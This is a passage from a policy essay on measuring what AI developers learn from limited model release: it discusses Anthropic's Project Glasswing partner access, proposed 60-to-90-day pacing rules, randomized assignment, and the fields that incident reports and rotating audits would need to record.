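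In Project Glasswing, Anthropic chose which companies got early access to Claude Mythos Preview rather than assigning access by lottery. Mosk compared 13 large American organizations that had access with Chinese firms that Anthropic's rules excluded. The organizations with access more than doubled the number of software flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

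Outside researchers then changed the comparison by shifting where they reported flaws. Those who had worked only on the favored companies' software reported 57 percent fewer flaws in it after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. In June, Anthropic also gave access to roughly 150 more organizations without naming them, so Mosk had to end a second comparison, with other non-Chinese firms, in May. Choosing partners by lot from suitable applicants would have given a clearer answer about the partners. Researchers would still have to score Anthropic itself to learn what limited release taught it.

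Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version "as an experiment" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Häggström considers 14 days far too short to slow AI down. It is also too short to measure learning, since Zhang and Esposito's reviewers produced only about one batch of scores in that time. The rule bars only capabilities research, so it tests one kind of internal use, not public release.

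The debate has mostly been about speed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A rule that postponed public release but allowed internal use would test OpenAI's claim much better. Researchers could compare models just above the rule's capability threshold with models just below it, unless developers deliberately kept models below it. A regulator could avoid that problem by randomly assigning each model a 60-day or 90-day wait after its developer submits it.

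### What incident reports and audits would have to record

In Zhang and Esposito's study, critical failures peaked at 6.3 percent of interviews and then fell to 2.5 percent. The researchers don't attribute the drop to learning from deployment, because they had no comparable agent that went without evaluation. The firm's records also had gaps. Quality rose most in late May, when the log showed no update to the agent in use. No log entry cited an evaluation finding, so nobody can tell whether the findings led to the repairs.

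To close those gaps, incident reports would have to identify the exact version of the model, how much it had been used, when the failure began, when someone noticed it and which later change was meant to fix it. They should also record whether a tester, an employee, a chosen partner, an outside researcher or a member of the public found it. Without that information, researchers can't distinguish what a developer learned through deployment from what it learned through testing.

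Reports also need a common scale of severity, so that thorough reporting doesn't count against a developer. Anthropic and several partners are drafting such a scale for methods of bypassing safeguards. The scale is based on how much a method adds to what attackers can already do, how many tasks it works for, and how easy it is to find and use.

The same auditors, or at least some of them, should return each round and examine both released and held-back products. The Decoder reported that Anthropic has proposed rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, so that companies can't pick the most lenient. Amodei also wants evaluators inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. These evaluators could plant failures without warning the safety team and check whether a launch had drawn staff from other products.

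Outside researchers would need access to the held-back models as well as the released ones, because the test compares the two. They should also publish their choice of products and method of analysis before seeing any scores, much as Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts in advance. Otherwise a developer could wait for the results and report only the products that improved.
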